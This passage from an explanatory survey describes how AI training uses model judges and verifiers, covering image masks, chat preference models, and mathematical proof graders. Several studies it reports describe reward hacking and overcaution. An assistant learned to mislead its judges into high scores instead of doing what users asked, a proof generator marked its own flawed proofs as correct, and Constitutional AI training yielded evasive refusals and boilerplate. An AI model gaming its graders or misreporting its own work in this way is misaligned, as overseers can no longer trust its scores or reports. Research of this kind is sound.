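To compare the model checkers with people, Carion and colleagues used cases that several people had checked. They set one person's answer aside and treated the majority answer of the others as correct. On the mask check, the model was right 77.7% of the time and the person 75%. On the completeness check, the model scored 81.1% and the person 81.8%.

The models were therefore about as accurate as a single human checker. However, the low human scores show how often people disagree, and a model trained on many people's answers may do well partly because it has learned the majority view. The percentages also don't separate wrongly accepted masks, the more harmful kind of error, from wrongly rejected ones.

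In a more practical test, the checkers improved SAM 3's own answers. SAM 3 alone scored 54.0 on the benchmark, against 72.8 for people. Its score rose to 61.2 when the completeness checker judged whether each object was present, and to 62.3 when the mask checker also removed bad masks. This gain directly measures a generation-verification gap. The checkers caught enough of SAM 3's mistakes to close nearly half the distance to human performance, which suggests that training on checked output could still improve the model.

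The fully synthetic dataset helped much less per example than the data people had helped to make. In tests with a smaller version of SAM 3, a model trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7. Adding 45% of the synthetic set, about 765 million image-phrase pairs, raised the score to 32.8. Adding 1% of the data that people had checked or repaired with the models' help, about 1.5 million pairs, raised it to 34.0.

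Much of that difference comes from what the datasets cover. The synthetic set contains only general web images with phrases taken from captions, while the benchmark also tests crowded scenes and specialised terms. On the benchmark's web images with caption phrases, the synthetic data did better than the 1% sample (34.5 against 30.8) but worse than the full set that people had worked on (40.3). Combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. Meta used the synthetic set for the main round of image training but left it out of the final round, which used only the most reliable labels.

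### New kinds of image

When the developers took the pipeline to a new domain, meaning an unfamiliar kind of image or vocabulary, the mask checker was typically as good as people straight away and could take over from them. The completeness checker was typically worse than people until the developers gave it a few thousand human labels from the new domain, so people had to keep doing some of that checking.

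This is probably because the mask check only involves judging what is already marked on the image, while the completeness check means looking for objects that may have been missed. A person who has never seen a platelet might be able to judge whether an outline in a blood sample has clean edges, but couldn't say whether every platelet had been outlined. Meta gives "platelet" as an example of a specialist term that SAM 3 struggles with.

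A model checker can be useful before it matches people. In another experiment, Carion and colleagues removed food and drink from the training data of both SAM 3 and its checkers. They then built three versions of a food dataset from the same candidate masks. One version had no checking, one had only model checking, and in the third people checked the masks and repaired the failures. They trained SAM 3 on each version, mixed half and half with high-quality data from other subjects.

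The unchecked masks helped a little. The model-checked masks helped far more, and as the data grew they caught up with the masks that people had checked and repaired. The model trained on them outperformed the combination of SAM 3 and checkers that had labelled its food data. This method needed no human labels for food, but it depended on human work in other subjects. When the developers left out the general data, all three versions did worse, and the model-checked version fell further behind the human-checked one, mainly because nobody had added the objects that SAM 3 had missed.

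## Chat assistants: from human preferences to model preferences

Unlike the outline of a dog in an image, the answer to a chat request often can't be checked against a fact. Two people can read the same two cover letters and reasonably prefer different ones. Developers therefore trained the first chat assistants on human preferences. From 2022 on, they used models to write example answers, then to do much of the comparing, and in some experiments to run nearly the whole loop.

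### InstructGPT and its reward model

OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from the base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three sets of prompts OpenAI used and the work that about 40 contractors did on them.

| Training stage | Prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Wrote good answers |
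| Reward model | 33,000 | Ranked four to nine model answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

One ranking contains many comparisons. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so 33,000 rankings hold somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. From these pairs, the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r. The predicted chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is

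1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

Although the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model did all the grading in the third stage. To stop InstructGPT from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, the developers subtracted from its reward a penalty that grew as its answers drifted from those of the version trained on demonstrations.

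Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Most of the rankings compared answers from models trained only on demonstrations, although the developers could have repeated the cycle by collecting rankings of each improved model's answers. Prompt collection was more like a flywheel. Contractors wrote the first prompts because GPT-3's users seldom sent it instructions. Once customers could try an early InstructGPT, most of the prompts for later versions came from their requests.

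Contractors agreed with each other about which answer was better roughly 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's preferences about as well as another contractor would have.

### Self-Instruct: 175 tasks become 52,000

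Training InstructGPT still required people to write demonstrations. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used GPT-3 to write them instead. They and their lab colleagues started a pool with 175 tasks they had written, each with one worked example. At each step, their program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 used these as examples to write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and obvious failures, such as an answer that repeated the input, but no person or model graded the answers for correctness.

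The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and 54% of the examples were right in every respect.

Training on this flawed material still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT trained on human demonstrations. On 252 new practical tasks, human raters placed the newly trained model 5 percentage points behind that InstructGPT. The errors probably did so little damage because even a wrong answer can show a base model the form of a reply.

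The gains nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. When Wang and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones from a stronger version of InstructGPT, the result improved by 10%, so the quality of the answers was limiting GPT-3 more than the quantity. That improvement came from distillation, however. Self-Instruct also retrained GPT-3 only once and never used the improved model to write a better set of examples. Later projects have added this feedback while keeping the human-written seed tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 and uses reinforcement learning with automatic scores to improve the model that writes the instructions.

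### Constitutional AI: comparing answers against principles

Anthropic had a model do some of the comparisons that people had been doing. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that people had trained only to be helpful, and tried to make it harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for each of two stages.

In the first stage, the assistant receives a prompt intended to provoke a harmful answer. It answers, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant recommended an app, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against the idea. The assistant revises its answer four times per prompt, and the developers fine-tune a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The first revision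 usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller improvements.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model is given both answers and a principle, and picks the better answer in a multiple-choice question. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The developers also recorded the judging model's confidence, so that a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. When they let the model reason in writing first, its confidence was almost always close to 100%, and they got better results by capping it at 60%.

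People had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model had written another 140,335. For each of these 182,831 prompts, a model made one comparison. The developers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so models supplied about 57% of the comparisons. They trained a reward model on both sets and used it for reinforcement learning in the same way as OpenAI.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The test somewhat favored the new assistant because the instructions to workers had changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers simply to choose the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, it told workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objections. The result still shows a practical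 advantage of written principles, which developers can change without collecting all the labels again.

Bai and colleagues did not repeat the process over several rounds. When they trained the assistant for too long, it became overly harsh or added reassuring boilerplate to most of its replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Adding more principles made the revisions more varied but no less harmful.

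### One model as writer and judge

The judge in Constitutional AI does not improve as the assistant does. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both assistant and judge so that training could improve both. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and two sets of seed data from a public collection of answers written and ranked by people. One set had 3,200 prompts with good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, with reasoning and scores that a model wrote and the researchers kept only if they matched the human rankings.

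Each round then goes as follows.

1. A separate, unchanging model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and a program averages the scores.
4. The researchers pair the best answer with the worst and train the model to favour the best.

They tested the model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% after training on the seed data to 15.4% after one round of judging itself and 20.4% after two. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and saw the same trend.

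The model's judging improved much less. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds of self-training. Without the 1,630 human-checked judging examples, agreement before self-training was only 65.1%, so those examples added over four times as much as the two rounds did.

Answering and judging seem to support each other. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports the reverse effect in a model that works with images, where training on about 40,000 preference comparisons also improved the model's answers.

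The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) suggests a theoretical explanation, using a simplified version of the method in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Training on that reward strengthens the model's existing preferences. In the simplest case, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This helps when the better answer is already the more likely one, but otherwise each round of training makes the better answer less likely.

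*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for four rounds on a smaller and newer model, Llama 3 8B, and found where it slows down. It also tested a version that trains the judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and learns from the one it considers more accurate. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark.

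| Round | Self-rewarding, AlpacaEval | Self-rewarding, Arena-Hard | With judge training, AlpacaEval | With judge training, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 24.2% | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 23.2% | 27.9% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 32.7% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 28.2% | 35.5% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Ordinary self-rewarding had almost stopped helping by the fourth round. Training the judge kept the AlpacaEval score rising, but the Arena-Hard evidence is weak because those scores have a margin of error of about two points. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say its growing biases held back the third.

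### Self-critique in a released assistant

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a model's judgement of its own answers to train Kimi K2, an assistant it released in 2025. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers divided the reinforcement learning tasks by whether the result could be checked. Programs graded most of the mathematics and code, and checked whether answers followed instructions such as a length limit. For creative writing and open questions, K2 compared its own answers in pairs, and the resulting ranking served as the reward.

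Three sets of rubrics guided those comparisons. The first sets out the basic values the company wants in an assistant, the second is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the third contains criteria the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of request. K2 first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, expecting this to improve its judgement on tasks without such answers too.

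The same training run also used a model judge to find factual claims that the text given to K2 didn't support, and another check to catch answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. For safety training, people wrote the first harmful requests, one model turned them into more elaborate attacks, and another judged whether the attacks had worked. The developers also cut off and penalised answers that exceeded a length budget. The training of K2's successor added reinforcement learning on text and images together (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

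Kimi's announcement of K2 describes learning from self-generated experience as a way to free models from the limits of human data. Going by the technical report, this is true of the amount of training data but not of the standards for judging responses, since people wrote or selected much of what the judge learned from. K2 could weigh most of the rubrics against its own learned preferences, because the developers made only some of them mandatory.

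### What model judges get wrong

The best-known fault of model judges is that they prefer longer answers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer more than doubled in length over two rounds, which may explain some of the higher win rate. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a rough measure of the effect by comparing versions of one model trained with and without a rule that favours shorter answers among those with similar scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version without the rule won 36.1% of its comparisons. A version with a strong form of the rule wrote answers about 12% shorter and won 32.0%. After a statistical correction for length, the version with the rule was slightly ahead, by 35.8% to 34.7%, so the longer answers had apparently gained about four points from length alone.

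The order of the options matters too, and training can make this worse. When the Llama 3 model compared two of its own judgements that gave the same score, it chose the one listed first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. It increasingly favoured higher scores too, choosing the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second when the scores differed. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

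Some habits of judges come from their instructions. The five-point scale that Yuan and colleagues used, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adopted, awards its fourth point to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". A judge following that scale will favour the chatbot style that it writes in itself. The wording of a scale can also greatly change how often a judge agrees with people. The same model agreed with human rankings 65% of the time using one five-point scale, but only 27% of the time using another, which described five levels of quality to choose from.

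Researchers have partial remedies. To reduce position bias, they can have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. To reduce the risk of favouritism, they can use a judge from a different family of models. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, describes averaging several judgements of the same answer, and the Llama 3 experiment averaged up to 11. Averaging evens out random errors but doesn't remove any bias that all the judgements share.

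### Training against a weaker judge

These biases matter most in training, where an assistant learns whatever its judge overrates. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for training three assistants, and then had the stronger judge score the assistants' answers.

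Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Assistants trained with one of these judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from it, but their scores from the stronger judge rose and then fell. Larger judges of this type, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT, didn't prevent it either.

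Other small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Assistants trained with these judges also did well with the stronger judge, but only if the small judge had learned from the stronger judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the stronger judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics from the stronger judge, yet assistants trained with either version did poorly with the stronger judge. A reasoning judge less than a third of that size scored only 85.9.

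Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from one of the successful assistants, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to write text that misled the judge into giving high marks, rather than do what users asked. The text also misled the stronger judge, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to warn against the trick. The same answers misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a later version of Arena-Hard, where the small assistant won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons and ranked above much larger models such as Gemini 2.5.

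The experiment is artificial because a model stood in for human preferences throughout, but many developers measure progress the same way. A rising score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless someone also reads the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in medicine and science. Stronger graders reduced the gaming but didn't end it, and answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

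Better judging also takes more computing power. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the assistant. They still describe training on feedback from people or models as the main method where answers can't be checked.

### What people still supply

People still decide what a good answer is. Their values determine whether they want an assistant to politely decline a harmful request or explain its objections. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured different answers depending on which instruction the company gave them, and more comparisons under the old instruction would only have produced more evasive replies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of principles for research was fairly ad hoc, and think a wider group of people should revise them.

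People also check the results. Anthropic used over 18,000 human comparisons to test its assistants, including those that had learned about harm entirely from a model's judgements. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two levels of model judge rewarded deceptive answers, and the deception was discovered only when people read them.

Finally, some preferences are missing from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. Those contractors disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. A reward model trained on their choices can predict the more common view, but it can't determine whose view should count. The contractors also had to guess from the prompt alone what each user wanted. Model judges have the same limitation, because only the person who asked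 for a cover letter, for example, knows whether it sounds like them.

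## Written mathematical proofs: a grader trained on expert marks

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check step by step. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on the reader's taste, so marking one ought to be easier to automate than choosing the better of two cover letters. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to mark proofs, starting from experts' marks. By the end of training, the model was labelling all the new proofs itself.

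### Why a correct answer is not enough

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method almost always fails on other fractions. A grader that checks only final answers would still reward it. Developers have nevertheless trained many models with such graders, and the models soon came close to full marks in contests that ask only for an answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that these models still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs that contain obvious errors.

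Comparing final answers can't show whether a proof is correct, because the question already states the conclusion. A model could write nonsense and end with the required sentence. Unlike a proof in Lean, an ordinary proof omits steps that a competent reader can fill in, cites theorems without restating their conditions and relies on unstated conventions. Deciding whether a missing step is a harmless omission or what needed to be proved takes mathematical judgement.

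### DeepSeek's verifier and the faults it could invent

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. One of its general models wrote candidate proofs and revised them several times, because its first drafts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then marked a random sample of the proofs on a three-level scale:

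- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The developers used these marks to train a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a mark. If the expert's mark is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its report follows the required format. Giving 0.5 to a proof that the expert marked 0 therefore earns half the full reward.

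This reward is weak because it depends only on the mark. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because step 7 divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that missed this error but wrongly faulted step 3 could also give 0 and earn the full reward. Training could then teach the verifier to invent faults, and a model trying to repair the proof would waste effort on step 3.

To prevent this, experts also marked the verifier's written criticisms, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. The developers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct mark with an entirely invented reason should earn nothing. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before.

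However, the meta-verifier measured that rise, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it. Liu and colleagues found that chat assistants trained against a model judge can learn to mislead it, so expert marks on the final criticisms would have been stronger evidence.

Meta-verification also can penalise only invented faults, not missed ones, because the meta-verifier is instructed to treat a report that finds no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. During the verifier's training, only the proof's own mark penalises a missed fault.

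### A model that marks its own proofs

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would mark highly. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in a single response, the generator tended to label the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's mark and 24% on the quality of the self-assessment.

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model grades its own proof 0 and describes the real flaw, and nothing if the model presents it as perfect. The model earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

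In each iteration, Shao and colleagues first improved the verifier, then used it as the starting point for the generator. They combined the abilities to check and write proofs in one model, which became the next verifier's starting point. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed marks on the new proofs to keep catching them.

### Replacing the experts with repeated checks

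At first the developers only sped up the experts' work, by running the verifier several times on each proof to give them a list of suspected faults to review. Reviewing suspected faults is easier than finding them from scratch, and the meta-verifier also does it, so the developers automated that step as well.

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m separate checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis is confirmed if a majority of the checks support it.
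3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest mark are confirmed, the proof gets that mark.
4. If the checks confirm no fault in any analysis, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues don't give their values of n, m and k. As an example, suppose n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, and that five analyses find nothing wrong, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0.

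| Analyses | Checks that support the fault | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Five giving 1 | None needed | – |
| One giving 0.5 | 2 of 5 | No |
| First giving 0 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Second giving 0 | 3 of 5 | Yes |

The proof gets 0 because two confirmed analyses give it the lowest mark, even though most of the analyses found no fault. If the checks had confirmed only one of those two, the proof would have been discarded or sent to an expert. If they had confirmed none of the three criticisms, the proof would have received 1.

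This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement.

The rule's most dangerous errors occur when every analysis misses a flaw. If each analysis has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, all eight will miss it about 6% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, all eight will miss it about 66% of the time, and the flawed proof will normally enter the training data with full marks. In practice, all eight probably miss a flaw more often than this, because repeated runs of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Proofs with the subtlest errors are therefore the most likely to get a wrong label, and they are also the ones the verifier most needs to learn from.

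### Who marked the results

DeepSeek used experts for its headline results and its own verifier for the rest.

| Test | Result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024 (12 problems) | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 (6 problems) | 5 solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 (6 problems) | 4 solved, 1 partly solved | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half but not on the advanced half | Experts |
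| 91 problems at the level of China's national high school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject | Its own verifier |
| Shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (31 problems) | Proofs improved over repeated revisions | Its own verifier |

The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates, and the best human score that year was 90. The contest results are good evidence that the model can write valid proofs. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's model was trained to score well with a verifier from the same loop and the other two were not.

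The three contest results also took far more computation than a single attempt. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. The proof for every fully solved problem had passed all 64, and on the unsolved problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This suggests that the verifier is reliable when run many times, although the three contests contain only 24 problems.

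### The missing error rate

Shao and colleagues do not report the error rate of the automatic labels or how many proofs and criticisms the experts marked. Without the second figure, readers cannot work out how much human marking the loop needed before it could run without more.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did check their automatic labels against human judgements in *ProofVerifier*. They asked three models for five judgements of each proof and kept only proofs on which all five judgements agreed. They sorted their data into 30 batches by the source of the problem, the model that produced the proof and the method it used. People then checked a sample from each batch, and the researchers discarded any batch in which the models agreed with people too rarely.

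They accepted 18 of the 30 batches and rejected the other 12 because unanimous agreement between models was not reliable enough in them. In the accepted batches, the labels matched people's judgements 94.3% of the time on average. At that rate, about 1,200 of the 20,904 examples in the final training set would be wrong. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for marking everything by hand.

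These figures don't transfer directly to DeepSeek, because its rule requires specific faults to be identified and then checked. But they show that people can catch bad labels with modest effort by checking a sample, and that an average over all the data would have hidden the bad batches.

### Testing graders step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), published a month before DeepSeek's results, is a demanding test of graders. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematical experts marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The marking, including several rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, marking one proof for each of DeepSeek's problems would take about 44,000 hours, though giving each proof a single overall mark would be much quicker.

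A step counted as wrong if it was not sufficiently justified or depended on an earlier mistake, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 model graders. The weaker ones accepted almost everything. For example, the published scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones. Another grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, missed an error in a solution by Gemini, which had shown that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

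GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions) of 89.7% on whole solutions. It scored 70.6% at naming the first wrong step. This supports DeepSeek's worry about rewarding a grader for its marks alone, since a grader can often tell that a proof fails without finding the error.

When a small model, gpt-oss-20b, took a majority vote over up to 16 quick analyses, it did hardly better than with one. Giving it more time to reason in a single analysis helped far more. This is better evidence against majority voting than against repeated checking, because a vote discards the rare analysis that finds the flaw, whereas DeepSeek's rule can keep that analysis if the checks confirm it.

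Newer models have not clearly raised the top score. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test a year later and measured 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on whole solutions. However, it gave the models different instructions, and with 200 solutions, a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

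The strongest independent support for meta-verification comes from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They had experts analyse 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then compared models' criticisms with the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis well enough. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12 percentage points.

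They also trained their own grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, adding one ingredient at a time. The last column below is the acceptance rate for valid proofs divided by the rate for invalid ones. This ratio is the factor by which the grader's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
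| Before training | 76% | 48% | 1.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 66% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66% | 28% | 2.4 |
| More expert annotations | 57% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81% | 23% | 3.5 |
| Accept only if all eight analyses accept | 79% | 15% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63% | 20% | 3.2 |

Rewarding the grader for good reasons also improved its verdicts, whereas DeepSeek saw no such improvement. However, the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between 33% and 28% is only a few proofs. The extra annotations made the grader too harsh, because most of the difficult proofs the experts had analysed were invalid. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions.

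The last ingredient cut wrong acceptances by about a third while making the grader reject very few more valid proofs. Like the DeepSeek rule, it lets a minority of critical analyses reject a proof, but it doesn't check whether their criticisms are real.

Yang and colleagues met a more extreme version of the problem. They rewarded their grader only for a correct verdict, which a random guess gives half the time. Garbled and repetitive reasoning sometimes ended in the correct verdict, so it earned rewards and became more common. Once the garbling was visible, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. They added another model to withhold the reward from garbled reasoning, but it checks only how the reasoning reads, not whether the mathematics is right.

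### Too lenient and too strict

General-purpose models were still lenient markers in 2026. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1,000 hours of expert marking on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. The best of its seven model graders, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. A stricter rubric barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts, so better instructions are unlikely to replace training on marked examples.

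A reference solution helps models grade proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions from the 2025 US olympiad and asked models to mark them out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. DeepSeek's verifier has neither, though it chooses between only three marks.

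Stronger models can err in the other direction. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that caught the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of 11 valid ones. One rejected proof divided by matrix entries that the problem's definition allowed to be zero. The expert marker had assumed, as specialists usually do, that they were not zero.

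Repeated checks won't remove this kind of error if they all apply the same overly literal standard. A generator trained against a grader this strict can also learn to spell out every trivial step.

### Training graders without new expert marks

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues got their marks from Lean instead of people. They asked a model to write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, without letting it see whether the Lean code worked. They labelled the written steps correct until the first one whose Lean version failed, and labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. A second model tried to separate mathematical errors from coding errors. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

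The "correct" labels are much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. In an early audit, another model disputed the label on 1 of 52 proofs marked correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 marked incorrect. The researchers then removed the failures that seemed to come from the Lean code, but even in the two largest groups they kept, the auditor rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

A small grader trained on these labels scored 72.8% on Pandit and colleagues' whole solutions, compared with 63.1% for one trained on a well-known set of about 800,000 human step marks. The human marks came from shorter problems with a final answer, so part of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean. The grader helped only a little in choosing a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem. It succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

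In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used models for both the examples and the marking. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion. They kept the incorrect proofs because even those might teach the small model how to write a proof. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which gpt-oss-20b marked its proofs using schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro.

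The small model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could reason for up to two million tokens per problem. People still supplied the problems and most of the reference solutions, which came from contests and an online forum. The experts' marks also influenced the small model indirectly, through DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. DeepSeek has released DeepSeekMath-V2 but, as Qu and colleagues note, not its training data, so other developers can learn from its proofs but can't check the marks behind them.

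## Software and computer use: tests as graders

A developer can run a program, unlike a written proof, to see whether it works. Programmers routinely write tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. They have also published an enormous amount of code on websites such as GitHub, often with its tests and a history of every change. Software therefore had both a grader that took little effort to run and a large supply of seed data before anyone trained a language model on it.

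### From a code change to a training task

A coding task consists of a repository (a project's code and its history), a prompt and a set of tests. Many tasks start from a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how to turn a merged pull request into a task.

1. A program separates the part of the change that fixed the problem from the part that added or altered tests.
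2. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs everything the project needs to run.
3. It creates a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.
4. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. An agent tries to repair scripts that don't meet this condition.

The model being trained then receives the old code and a description of the problem. It earns the reward if its own change makes the tests pass.

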